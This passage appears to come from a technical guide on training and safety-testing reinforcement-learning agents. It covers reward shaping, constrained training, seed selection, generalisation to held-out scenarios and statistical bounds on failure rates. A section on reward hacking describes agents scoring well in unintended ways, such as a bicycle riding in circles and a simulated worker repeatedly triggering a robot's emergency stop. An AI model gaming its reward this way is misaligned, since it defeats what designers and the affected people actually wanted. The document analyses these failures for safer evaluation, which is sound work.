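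Rerunning the library can't reveal a new fault in a place that no entry covers, as in level 3, so the team needs to run a new search with at least the same budget as the last one. With a smaller budget, the search may find fewer failures even if the retrained agent is no safer.

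## Changing the reward and the training settings

More training on a failed scenario helps only if safe behaviour earns more reward there than the failure did. Otherwise the agent is already doing what it is rewarded for, and more training will make it fail more consistently.

Developers can check this by comparing the total discounted reward of a failed run from the failure library with that of a safe run through the same scenario, perhaps by a rule-based controller. If the failed run scores higher, the reward makes a bad trade-off and has to change. If the safe run scores higher, the agent hasn't learned to earn that reward, and more practice or some guidance along the way may be enough. Developers can also repeat the comparison with a higher discount factor. If the safe run scores higher only then, the original discount factor gives too little weight to later rewards and penalties.

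Similarly, CARD (one of the automated systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*) keeps recordings from earlier iterations and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful runs above the failed ones before training with that reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, but warns that the metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they believe.

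Such checks cover only behaviour that somebody has recorded. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) therefore searches for new scenarios in which the current reward leads to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise it. In one such scenario, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars, where most people would not have looked for a failure. With a simulated designer, the search led to better rewards than picking scenarios at random or by apparent difficulty.

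### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

If the only reward comes at the end of a task, the agent may take a very long time to find it. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point together, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

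Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are harmless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. On each move from s to the next state s′, the agent receives this extra reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extras add up to:

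$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle terms cancel because each step subtracts what the step before it added. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the episode starts and not on what the agent does. Every policy's expected score from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal also takes away 3 points for each step back. The agent then loses 2 points by going back and forth, as it did before the hint.

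The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. If a developer gives a crashed car a potential of −50 and ends the episode there, the −50 never cancels, so it acts as a crash penalty rather than a hint. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term that isn't based on a potential may change the best policy, unless it only rescales the whole reward or the designer knows more about the environment.

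A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still earn. If the estimate were perfect, the agent would only have to look one step ahead. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step and moves as intended about 80% of the time, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that uses the potential as its first guess of each state's value makes the same updates as one that receives the extra reward. A poor potential therefore slows learning, as a poor first guess would, but doesn't change the goal.

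The theorem is about the best policy, which a trained network rarely finds. Shaping can therefore still change the trained agent, for better or worse, and the team has to retest after adding it, as after any other change. Shaping also can't fix a bad trade-off in the reward. The reward for the car in the first section penalized crashing at once less than driving too close for a minute, and crashing would still be the car's best policy under every possible potential.

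### What a penalty buys

A penalty does change the best policy, and a small example shows by how much. A risky route pays 10 points if the car arrives without a crash, and a safe route always pays 9. Let p be the chance of a crash on the risky route and C the penalty for one. The safe route wins if:

$$10(1-p) - pC < 9 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad C > \frac{1}{p} - 10$$

The penalty has to exceed 10 if the chance of a crash is 5%, and 990 if it is 0.1%. Developers can therefore choose a penalty by picking the crash rate at which both routes should have the same expected reward. Choosing 990 means accepting one crash in 1,000 trips in exchange for one extra point.

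However, the car's crash rate on the risky route changes during training. With a penalty of 100, the car avoids that route if it would crash there more than about 0.9% of the time. Suppose the rate starts at 5%, and practice on saved failures brings it down to 0.5%. The risky route is now worth 9.45 points, more than the safe route, so the car starts to use it. It then crashes more often than when it avoided the route, even though its driving has improved.

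Setting a very high penalty doesn't solve this, because the agent has to learn from the crashes it experiences. With a crash rate of 0.1% and a penalty of 2,000, the risky route is worth 7.99 points on average, less than the safer route's 9. But about nine in ten batches of 100 risky trips contain no crash, and in those the risky route looks 1 point better. In a batch with one crash, it looks 19 points worse. Most training updates therefore move the network slightly towards the risky route, and occasional ones move it sharply away. A larger penalty makes those occasional updates larger but no more frequent.

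If the penalty is large enough, the agent may avoid the whole area or refuse to move, and then it never collects the experience it needs to learn to drive there carefully. Some developers cap or scale rewards to keep the updates stable, but a cap also removes much of the penalty. Even modest increases have side effects. When the invented team doubled the penalty for short gaps, its car braked too sharply on dry roads.

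### Limits instead of penalties

Constrained training lets developers set the acceptable amount of harm and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The agent has to earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost, J_c, stays at or below a limit d. A common way to do this is to subtract the cost from the reward with a weight λ, the multiplier, and adjust λ during training:

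$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

Here J_r is the expected reward and η is a small step size. The multiplier grows while the agent exceeds its limit, which gives safety more weight, and shrinks once the agent is below it.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every agent for 500 million steps and counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. A win means the highest reward among the methods that were safe on that task. These are five of the eight methods:

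| Method | Safe on | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the cost | 12% of tasks | 2 |
| PPO, cost subtracted as a plain penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with an adjusted multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| P3O, which raises the penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS, which restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |

The adjusted multiplier was by far the most reliable at keeping costs down, but its agents rarely earned the most reward. A plain penalty might have done better with a weight tuned for each task, but the adjusted multiplier avoids that tuning. The final results also don't show whether agents exceeded the cost limit during training. When a humanoid had to walk under a speed limit, all four constrained methods tracked through training ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier.

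A limit on average cost doesn't bound the cost of any single episode. In the route example, suppose the chance of a crash on the risky route is 5% and the developers allow crashes on 1% of trips. The best policy within that limit takes the risky route on one trip in five. The average crash rate is then 1%, but a passenger on one of the risky trips still faces a 5% chance of a crash. The multiplier eventually fluctuates around 10, the break-even penalty from before.

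Averages also hide concentrated harm, as with the delivery vehicle's time in unsafe zones. Because costs are never negative, an average of 25 guarantees little more than that at most a quarter of episodes have a cost of 100 or more. Tomilin and colleagues define their limit as applying from every starting state but test the average over 128 episodes, so an agent that always breaks the limit from a few starting positions could pass.

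Developers can set stricter limits. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold, and a cap on the cost of every single step:

$$P\left(\sum_t c_t > \eta\right) \leq \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_t \leq \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } t$$

In these formulas, η is the threshold and ε is the cap. A rule that a car must always stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead is a limit on every step, and it is harder to train for because one bad moment breaks it. Rare harm remains a problem for all of these limits. Suppose the limit is one crash in 1,000 trips and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier after every batch of 100 trips. Most batches have no crashes, so the algorithm lowers the multiplier, then raises it sharply when a batch has one.

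### Too cautious to arrive

Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, tested reward shaping against a moving adversary. Their agent had to cross a 6 by 6 grid while the adversary, a second learning agent, earned reward for colliding with it. The agent lost 1 point per step and 100 for a collision, and gained 100 at the goal. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The agent collided in 86% of episodes when it couldn't see the cells around it, and in around 40% when it could.

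The researchers then tried three defences. Two were shaping terms, one with a potential based on the distance to the goal and the other with a potential based on how often the agent had avoided collisions in its current cell. The third was a rule that replaced any move into the adversary with the agent's second choice. They also built a probability model of each trained agent and used PRISM, the model checker from the delivery vehicle study, to calculate the agent's chance of reaching the goal.

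| Defence | Collision rate after training | Average reward per training episode | Chance of reaching the goal in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | −104 | 0 |
| Shaping by distance | 5% | 23 | 10% |
| Shaping by past collisions | 30% | −63 | 0 |
| Rule against collisions | 0% | −100 | 0 |

The agent with the rule avoided every collision, but its average of −100 is what an agent gets by wandering for 100 steps without arriving, and that is roughly what it did. Shaping by past collisions also failed, because the adversary kept moving and a cell's collision record was a poor guide to whether the cell was currently safe. The shaping potential also changed as the record grew, so the proof for a fixed potential doesn't apply.

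Nouwou Mindom and colleagues concluded that none of the four agents was safe. That seems right, though the model checking is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model tracks the agent's position but not the adversary's, and the properties they checked are about reaching the goal, not about collisions. The 10% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rewards. An agent that averages 23 points must have reached the goal in well over half of its training episodes, unless the totals include a lot of shaping reward. The paper prints the potential as the distance to the goal, which would reward moving away from it, so the researchers presumably used minus the distance.

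### Starting from the hazard

In medicine, an agent can reach a good result in a harmful way. In septic shock, a severe reaction to infection, fluids alone can't keep up a patient's blood pressure, so doctors add drugs called vasopressors. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and drugs, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system that uses reinforcement learning to recommend treatment.

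If the reward depends only on whether the patient survives, a policy that swings the dose up and down can score as well as one that holds it steady. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia and colleagues started from the clinical workflow and its hazards. They identified sudden changes in vasopressor dose as a major hazard and redesigned the learned model to meet safety requirements that address it.

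A developer who adds a penalty to discourage such jumps usually has to add the previous dose to the agent's observations too, because the size of a jump depends on it. Without that dose in the state, the agent can't predict which actions will be penalized, so the penalty mostly adds noise to the reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The circling bicycle and the simulated factory worker that kept triggering a robot's emergency stop are both examples. It happens because training searches for whatever behavior scores best, not because the agent intends to cheat. A better search is more likely to find ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted.

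Automated reward design adds a second search, in which a language model looks for rewards that lead to high benchmark scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared those scores with two people's ratings of whether the robot had completed its task. The correlation was 0.78 for a robot arm doing simple jobs, 0.36 for care robots and 0.26 for humanoids. Part of the difficulty is that people can't see some of what matters, such as how hard a robot presses on someone's arm. The camera angle also hid the outcome in some clips that an AI judge had scored, which nobody knew until a person looked at them.

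The comparison suggests that clever ways of revising rewards won't close this gap. Only four of 30 design choices clearly improved the results, and those four were fairly simple, such as keeping the best version from each training run. Further iterations produced smaller and smaller improvements, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

Some teams train a network to predict how people would judge behaviour, and use its output as the reward. According to *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that network can be accurate on recorded behaviour and still produce a bad policy, because training leads the agent into behaviour the recordings don't cover.

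Measuring the harm directly works better than judging it by eye. For the care robot, training could penalize force on the patient's arm, and the tests could require that force to stay below a limit. This would address only that harm, not any others that the reward and tests miss.

### Rewards that suit only one set-up

Booth and colleagues studied what else goes wrong when people design rewards by trial and error. They used a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

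Researchers trained agents with 5,196 different rewards, ranked the rewards by true score, and repeated this with other settings. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In a test with 1,000 repeats, one reward led to a total score of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. A team that tunes its reward and then changes the discount factor may therefore have to retune the reward.

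Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning then each spent an hour choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the game. Almost all added shaping, although the agents could learn without it. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

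To get the 68%, Booth and colleagues tested each reward with three standard algorithms, regardless of which algorithm the participant had chosen. They counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same person did much better with any of the three. A participant could therefore have picked the best reward for their own set-up and still have it counted as overfitted. The result shows that the rewards transferred badly to other algorithms, which matters whenever a team changes its algorithm between rounds.

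Whether a reward worked also depended on the scenario. The best policy was the correct one for 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. With one participant's reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Each agent trained on a single layout, so a designer could easily settle on a reward that worked only in the layouts that happened to come up.

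In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training scenarios, and infer from it what the real objective might be. Their agent plans cautiously in unfamiliar scenarios, where the reward gives little evidence of that objective. For a team whose agent doesn't plan this way, the lesson is to check a new reward on many scenarios, including those far from the failure that prompted it.

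### Settings and seeds

Changing the settings can matter as much as changing the reward. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one PPO setting, the limit on how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. In a task where a robot pushes a block, this raised the reward of three safety methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of the previous best method.

Two training runs with the same reward and settings but different random seeds can produce very different agents, so a team that tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the team tries each setting once, the best score will overstate that setting's performance by about 19 points on average. Averaging five seeds per setting reduces the error to about 8 points.

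Eimer and colleagues measured the gap between tuning seeds and new ones. The following results are for three automatic tuning methods on two pendulum tasks, and lower scores are better:

| Task and tuning method | Tuning seeds | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DEHB | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| Acrobot, DEHB | 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
| Acrobot, random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
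| Acrobot, random search | 5 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 1 | 77.8 | 840.7 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 3 | 133.3 | 171.0 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 5 | 134.0 | 661.3 |

On Acrobot, the settings DEHB found scored best during tuning but did more than four times worse on new seeds. Random search, the simplest of the three methods, held up best on the new seeds. Using more tuning seeds sometimes helped, but beyond three the results generally got worse again, perhaps because the methods had a budget of only ten full training runs. Settings therefore still need testing on separate seeds, however many were used for tuning.

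Eimer and colleagues also recommend fixing the list of settings and the tuning budget in advance. Old and new versions should get the same amount of tuning, or the new one may perform better just because it got more. Keeping the tuning and evaluation seeds separate takes almost no effort. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, started its tuning seeds at 100,000, well away from its evaluation seeds.

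The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the task. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with up to 20 seeds. Averaged over tasks, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. By contrast, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found little variation between seeds for agents that learned to reach goals from recorded data. The typical spread in success rate was still 5 to 7 percentage points, which is large if a gate requires 99.9%.

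More seeds don't reduce every kind of noise, though. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates variation between training seeds, which calls for more training runs; variation between test maps, which calls for more maps; and chance within the test runs, which calls for more repeats. If a team trains one agent with its new reward and tests it 10,000 times, it learns a lot about that agent but almost nothing about whether the new reward is better.

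Deployment requires only one good agent, so a team can train ten networks with different seeds and keep the one that does best on the development tests. Its score will be too high, for the same reason as the score of the best of 20 settings, so the team has to test it again on fresh scenarios. The team should also examine the nine networks it rejected, because if three of them drive dangerously, the next retraining with the same reward could easily produce another dangerous driver.

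## What a pass on held-out scenarios shows

An agent's score in training is a poor guide to how it will do in scenarios it hasn't practised. Some of the clearest evidence comes from video games, where a program can generate any number of new levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun, in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on fixed sets of levels and then tested them on new levels from the same generator:

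| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved when new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| No limit | 90.9% | 90.0% |

The agents trained on only 100 levels scored highest in training and lowest in the test, so a team choosing by training score would have picked the wrong agent. A deeper network needed fewer levels to close the gap between training and test scores, but its training score was no better a guide to its test score. The training score stayed between 97.7% and 99.4%, while the share of new levels solved ranged from 67% to 98%.

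*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment, agents always trained on the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels, but a test on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

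A lower score would matter less if agents failed harmlessly. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cross a small grid with one goal and one square of lava. They treated running out of time as acceptable and stepping in the lava as a catastrophe. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, a standard agent sometimes walked into the lava on new ones, although it had met lava many times. Averaging nine networks, or adding a classifier that blocked dangerous moves, made this much rarer.

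In a simplified CoinRun, averaging five agents didn't significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that averaging makes the actions less consistent from one step to the next. Inconsistent actions do little harm on a grid, but a jump in CoinRun lasts about five steps, and the character can't change course in mid-air.

### Closing the gap

More recent experiments show that the gap can almost disappear if the agent trains on enough scenarios. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 10,000 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They used self-play, which means the same policy drove every car in the scene. On average, 0.38% of the cars in a training scene collided, compared with 0.44% in 10,000 held-out scenes. In *Human-like autonomy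 emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training scenes. A policy trained on 10 scenes caused a collision in 14% of held-out tests against recorded traffic. A policy trained on 50,000 did so in 0.5% to 1%.

A small gap does not guarantee a low failure rate. In the 2025 study, at least one car crashed, left the road or missed its goal in 896 of the 10,000 held-out scenes, or about 9%. The 0.44% is lower because it is an average over cars, so a gate's definition has to state whether the limit applies per car or per scene. The worst failures clustered in rare situations such as roundabouts and tight corners.

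With narrow training, the gap between training and held-out performance is still large in 2026. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin and meals for simulated people with diabetes. Each agent trained on one patient and then treated nine others. The targets were a risk index below 5 and blood glucose within the safe range more than 80% of the time. Seven of the eight training algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none of the seven met either on the new patients. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes lasted seven, which may explain part of the drop.

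The eighth algorithm did slightly better on new patients than on the one it was trained on, but it kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for both. The gap was small only because the algorithm did badly on all of them. A low accident rate can also mislead. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), one agent had a catastrophe in only 2% of held-out episodes on a racing task because it hardly moved. A gate therefore needs to require the controller to finish the task and stay within a limit on harm.

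The held-out scenarios also have to differ enough from the training scenarios to be informative. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that language models trained with reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions did almost as well on its test questions as models trained on the test questions themselves. The paper attributes this to likely redundancy in the data sets. A driving scenario generator that keeps producing the same few junctions with different car colours would create a similar problem.

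### From a clean record to a failure rate

The usual way to measure performance on unseen scenarios is to run many of them and count the successes, which *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) calls brute-force testing. The paper instead checks the agent's behaviour against certificates of correct generalisation. In its experiments, agents with fewer certificate violations also solved more tasks. These checks help to rank agents and locate faults, but enforcing a limit on the failure rate still requires counting failures.

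Suppose a frozen agent fails with probability p in a scenario drawn at random from its operating domain. If the draws are independent, it passes n scenarios in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

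| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

*REIN* (2026) uses the same formula for language models. If a model answers a question eight times and is never right, it could still have a 31% chance of answering correctly.

The hypothetical motorway car from the first section had to pass all 500 acceptance scenarios, but a car that did so could still fail in up to 1 scenario in 167. If it met 100 such scenarios a day, it would fail about every two days at that rate. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the team would need 2,995 runs without a failure.

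The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not how likely this agent is to be safe. If a team tested many agents that each failed in exactly 1 scenario in 1,000, about 5% of them would get through 2,995 runs without a failure. The risk of passing such an agent is therefore about 5% for a single attempt, and it grows if the team can try again with another version.

The formula also holds only if the agent is fixed and the scenarios are independent random draws from the operating domain. Retraining produces a different agent, so the bound for version 5 doesn't apply to version 6. Scenarios can also fail to be independent without anyone noticing. If a generator makes 500 scenarios by producing ten variants of each of 50 basic situations, and the agent nearly always passes or fails all ten variants together, the test gives little more information than 50 independent runs. The bound is then close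 to 5.8%, instead of the 0.6% that 500 independent scenarios would give.

Pooling trials from different tasks also treats their outcomes as interchangeable, as *Memory Without Curation* (2026) notes when it pools robot trials across the tasks in a benchmark. A robot that always succeeds at nine tasks and fails half the time at the tenth has a pooled success rate of 95%, which is not its success rate on any of the ten.

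### When some runs fail

If the agent fails k times in n runs, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. With k = 0, it reduces to the formula for a run with no failures. The invented car failed 3 of its 500 acceptance scenarios, so its observed failure rate was 0.6%, but the upper bound was 1.54%.

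*CORE-RL* (2026) allows deployment only if the bound is at or below a chosen limit. The team must choose both the limit, which is the failure rate it is willing to accept, and the confidence level, which determines how often an agent failing at that rate could pass by luck. A higher confidence level makes the test stricter, but it can't compensate for a limit that allows too much harm. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) uses the same bound during planning to certify the risk of a candidate plan from simulated runs.

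A rule of zero failures needs the fewest runs, but it also rejects many good agents. All three gates in this table show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing for an agent that fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99% |

An agent ten times better than required would fail the first gate about one time in four. The developers would then retrain a good controller because of bad luck, and retraining could introduce new faults. If runs take little time and compute, it makes sense to allow a few failures and test for longer. The developers have to set this rule in advance, though, because adding runs only after seeing a failure changes the test.

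### Recounting the drone and delivery vehicle tests

The forest drone reached its target in all 20 flights around a tree in still air. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, or about one flight in seven. This bound covers only failures to reach the target, not flying too close to the tree, which the drone did.

Senczyszyn and colleagues considered the drone safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 metres per second, where it succeeded 95% of the time. If that figure also comes from 20 flights, the drone failed once, and its true failure rate could be as high as 21.6%. On the same assumption, it succeeded in 11 of 20 flights in medium wind and 8 of 20 in heavy wind. The drop from 19 successes to 11 is probably real, because chance alone would produce such a large drop less than 1% of the time. But the drop from 11 to 8 is too small to show that heavy wind is worse than medium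 wind, and the drop from 20 to 19 is too small to show that light wind has any effect.

The delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions. It succeeded in 602 of the developers' 1,000 trials, which Imrie and colleagues counted as meeting the requirement. But the same calculation, applied to successes, gives a 95% lower bound of about 57.6% on its success rate, so the trials don't show that the vehicle meets the requirement. It would have needed about 626 successes to show that.

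The verification team drew missions for its 500 random trials in the same way, so it is reasonable to combine the two sets. That gives 906 successes in 1,500 trials and raises the lower bound only to about 58.3%. If the true success rate is the observed 60.4%, it would take around 40,000 trials for the lower bound to reach 60%, and training a slightly better vehicle would be easier than running that many.

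In the 250 targeted trials, where the vehicle started near the obstacle, it succeeded 144 times. That is also 57.6%, but here the figure is the observed success rate. A vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would do this badly or worse in about a quarter of such tests. Neither the random trials nor the targeted ones therefore establish whether the vehicle meets the requirement. Sending it back was still right if the gate requires evidence that the vehicle is good enough, because the trials didn't provide that evidence.

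The collision results are stronger. The vehicle hit the obstacle in about 76 of the developers' 1,000 trials, which gives an upper bound on the collision rate of around 9%, below the 10% limit. In the targeted trials it hit the obstacle 19 times in 250, almost the same rate, but the upper bound is about 11%. The vehicle appeared to meet the collision requirement near the obstacle, but there were too few targeted trials to confirm it.

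None of these bounds can be applied to the limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, because the published averages don't show how many missions exceeded it. If 1,000 missions all stayed within the limit, that would show that at most 0.3% of missions exceed it. Read literally, the requirement is that the vehicle never exceeds the limit, which no number of missions could show.

### Hard scenarios and real-world rates

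Developers naturally want difficult scenarios in an acceptance set, since ordinary traffic rarely reveals much. But the failure rate on a difficult set depends mainly on how many difficult scenarios the team put in. To estimate a real-world rate, the team has to weight each type of scenario by how often it occurs:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here wᵢ is the share of real driving that belongs to type i, and fᵢ is the agent's failure rate in that type. With invented numbers for a motorway car:

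| Type of scenario | Share of real driving | Test runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 1% | 200 | 10 |
| Hard braking on a wet road | 0.5% | 200 | 4 |
| Everything else | 98.5% | 100 | 0 |

The car failed in 14 of 500 runs, or 2.8%. After weighting, the estimate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.005 × 2% = 0.06%, almost fifty times lower. The raw figure probably greatly overstates how often the car would fail on the road.

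However, the 0.06% is too optimistic as a basis for deployment because it assumes that the car never fails in ordinary driving. The evidence for that is 100 clean runs, which are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. Because ordinary driving makes up almost all of the car's driving, the real-world rate could also be nearly 3%. With 5,000 clean runs of ordinary driving, this part of the uncertainty would shrink to about 0.06%. A team that fills its acceptance set with hard cases may therefore have the least evidence about ordinary driving.

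The estimate also depends on the weights. If close cut-ins make up 5% of driving instead of 1%, it rises from 0.06% to 0.26%. The team needs traffic records to set these shares, and they may not exist for some scenarios. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues ranked 10,000 held-out scenes by how often the test car's recorded path crossed the paths of others, and selected the top 200 to study interactions. Those scenes are 2% of the collection, so the team could give them that weight. But the team can't weight a scenario from a failure library, or from a search that only looked for crashes, because it has no known share.

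### Accidents too rare to count

Rates per scenario can also sound more impressive than they are. The Waymo scenes last nine seconds, so 10,000 of them contain 25 hours of driving. If the car under test passed every one, its failure rate could still be as high as one per 8.3 hours, by the rule of three. According to Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, human drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. Showing that a car does at least as well would take about 2.4 million kilometres without such a crash.

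In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the developers changed the software in the meantime, they would have to justify counting the earlier miles.

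Aviation faced this problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that could acceptably fail around once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one copy about 342,000 years and 10,000 copies running in parallel about 34 years. Butler and Finelli also considered combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. That works only if the programs fail independently, and testing can't establish independence at such low rates either.

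Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead people to believe. Suppose that someone has no prior reason to favour any failure rate λ over another, and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another s hours is:

$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

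If s equals t, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, which doesn't justify confidence about a billion. Anyone that confident must already have been fairly confident before the test, for other reasons.

### Faster simulation and rare-event methods

Computers have since made testing on this scale much faster. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained their policy for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, simulating 275 million miles of driving at 25 miles per hour would take under two weeks. Simulating Butler and Finelli's 342,000 years would take about nine years on one card, or three and a half days on 1,000 cards.

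A long simulation can therefore give a very low bound on the failure rate in the simulator. How well that bound applies to real roads depends on whether the simulator produces the same dangers at the same frequency. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), policies that had almost no collisions with the kind of traffic they had trained against had about ten times as many with another traffic model. The supply of real scenes is also limited. The Waymo training set contains 500,000 scenes, or 1,250 hours. A car that had never trained on them could pass every one and still fail, on average, once every 417 hours. Rerunning the same scenes would take more computing time without adding new traffic.

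Rare-event methods can reduce the number of simulated runs needed. In the earlier example, adaptive multilevel splitting gave an estimated collision probability of 1 in 20,000 from 4,600 runs. Under ideal conditions, the typical error of that estimate would be about 19%, compared with more than 200% for 4,600 random runs. However, splitting can miss failures that come without warning. The rule of three covers those too, which is partly why it needs so many runs.

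### Evidence from before the test

A team can also bring in evidence from before the test, using Bayesian statistics. *Memory Without Curation* starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates that after each robot trial. After n clean runs, this gives a 95% upper limit of:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

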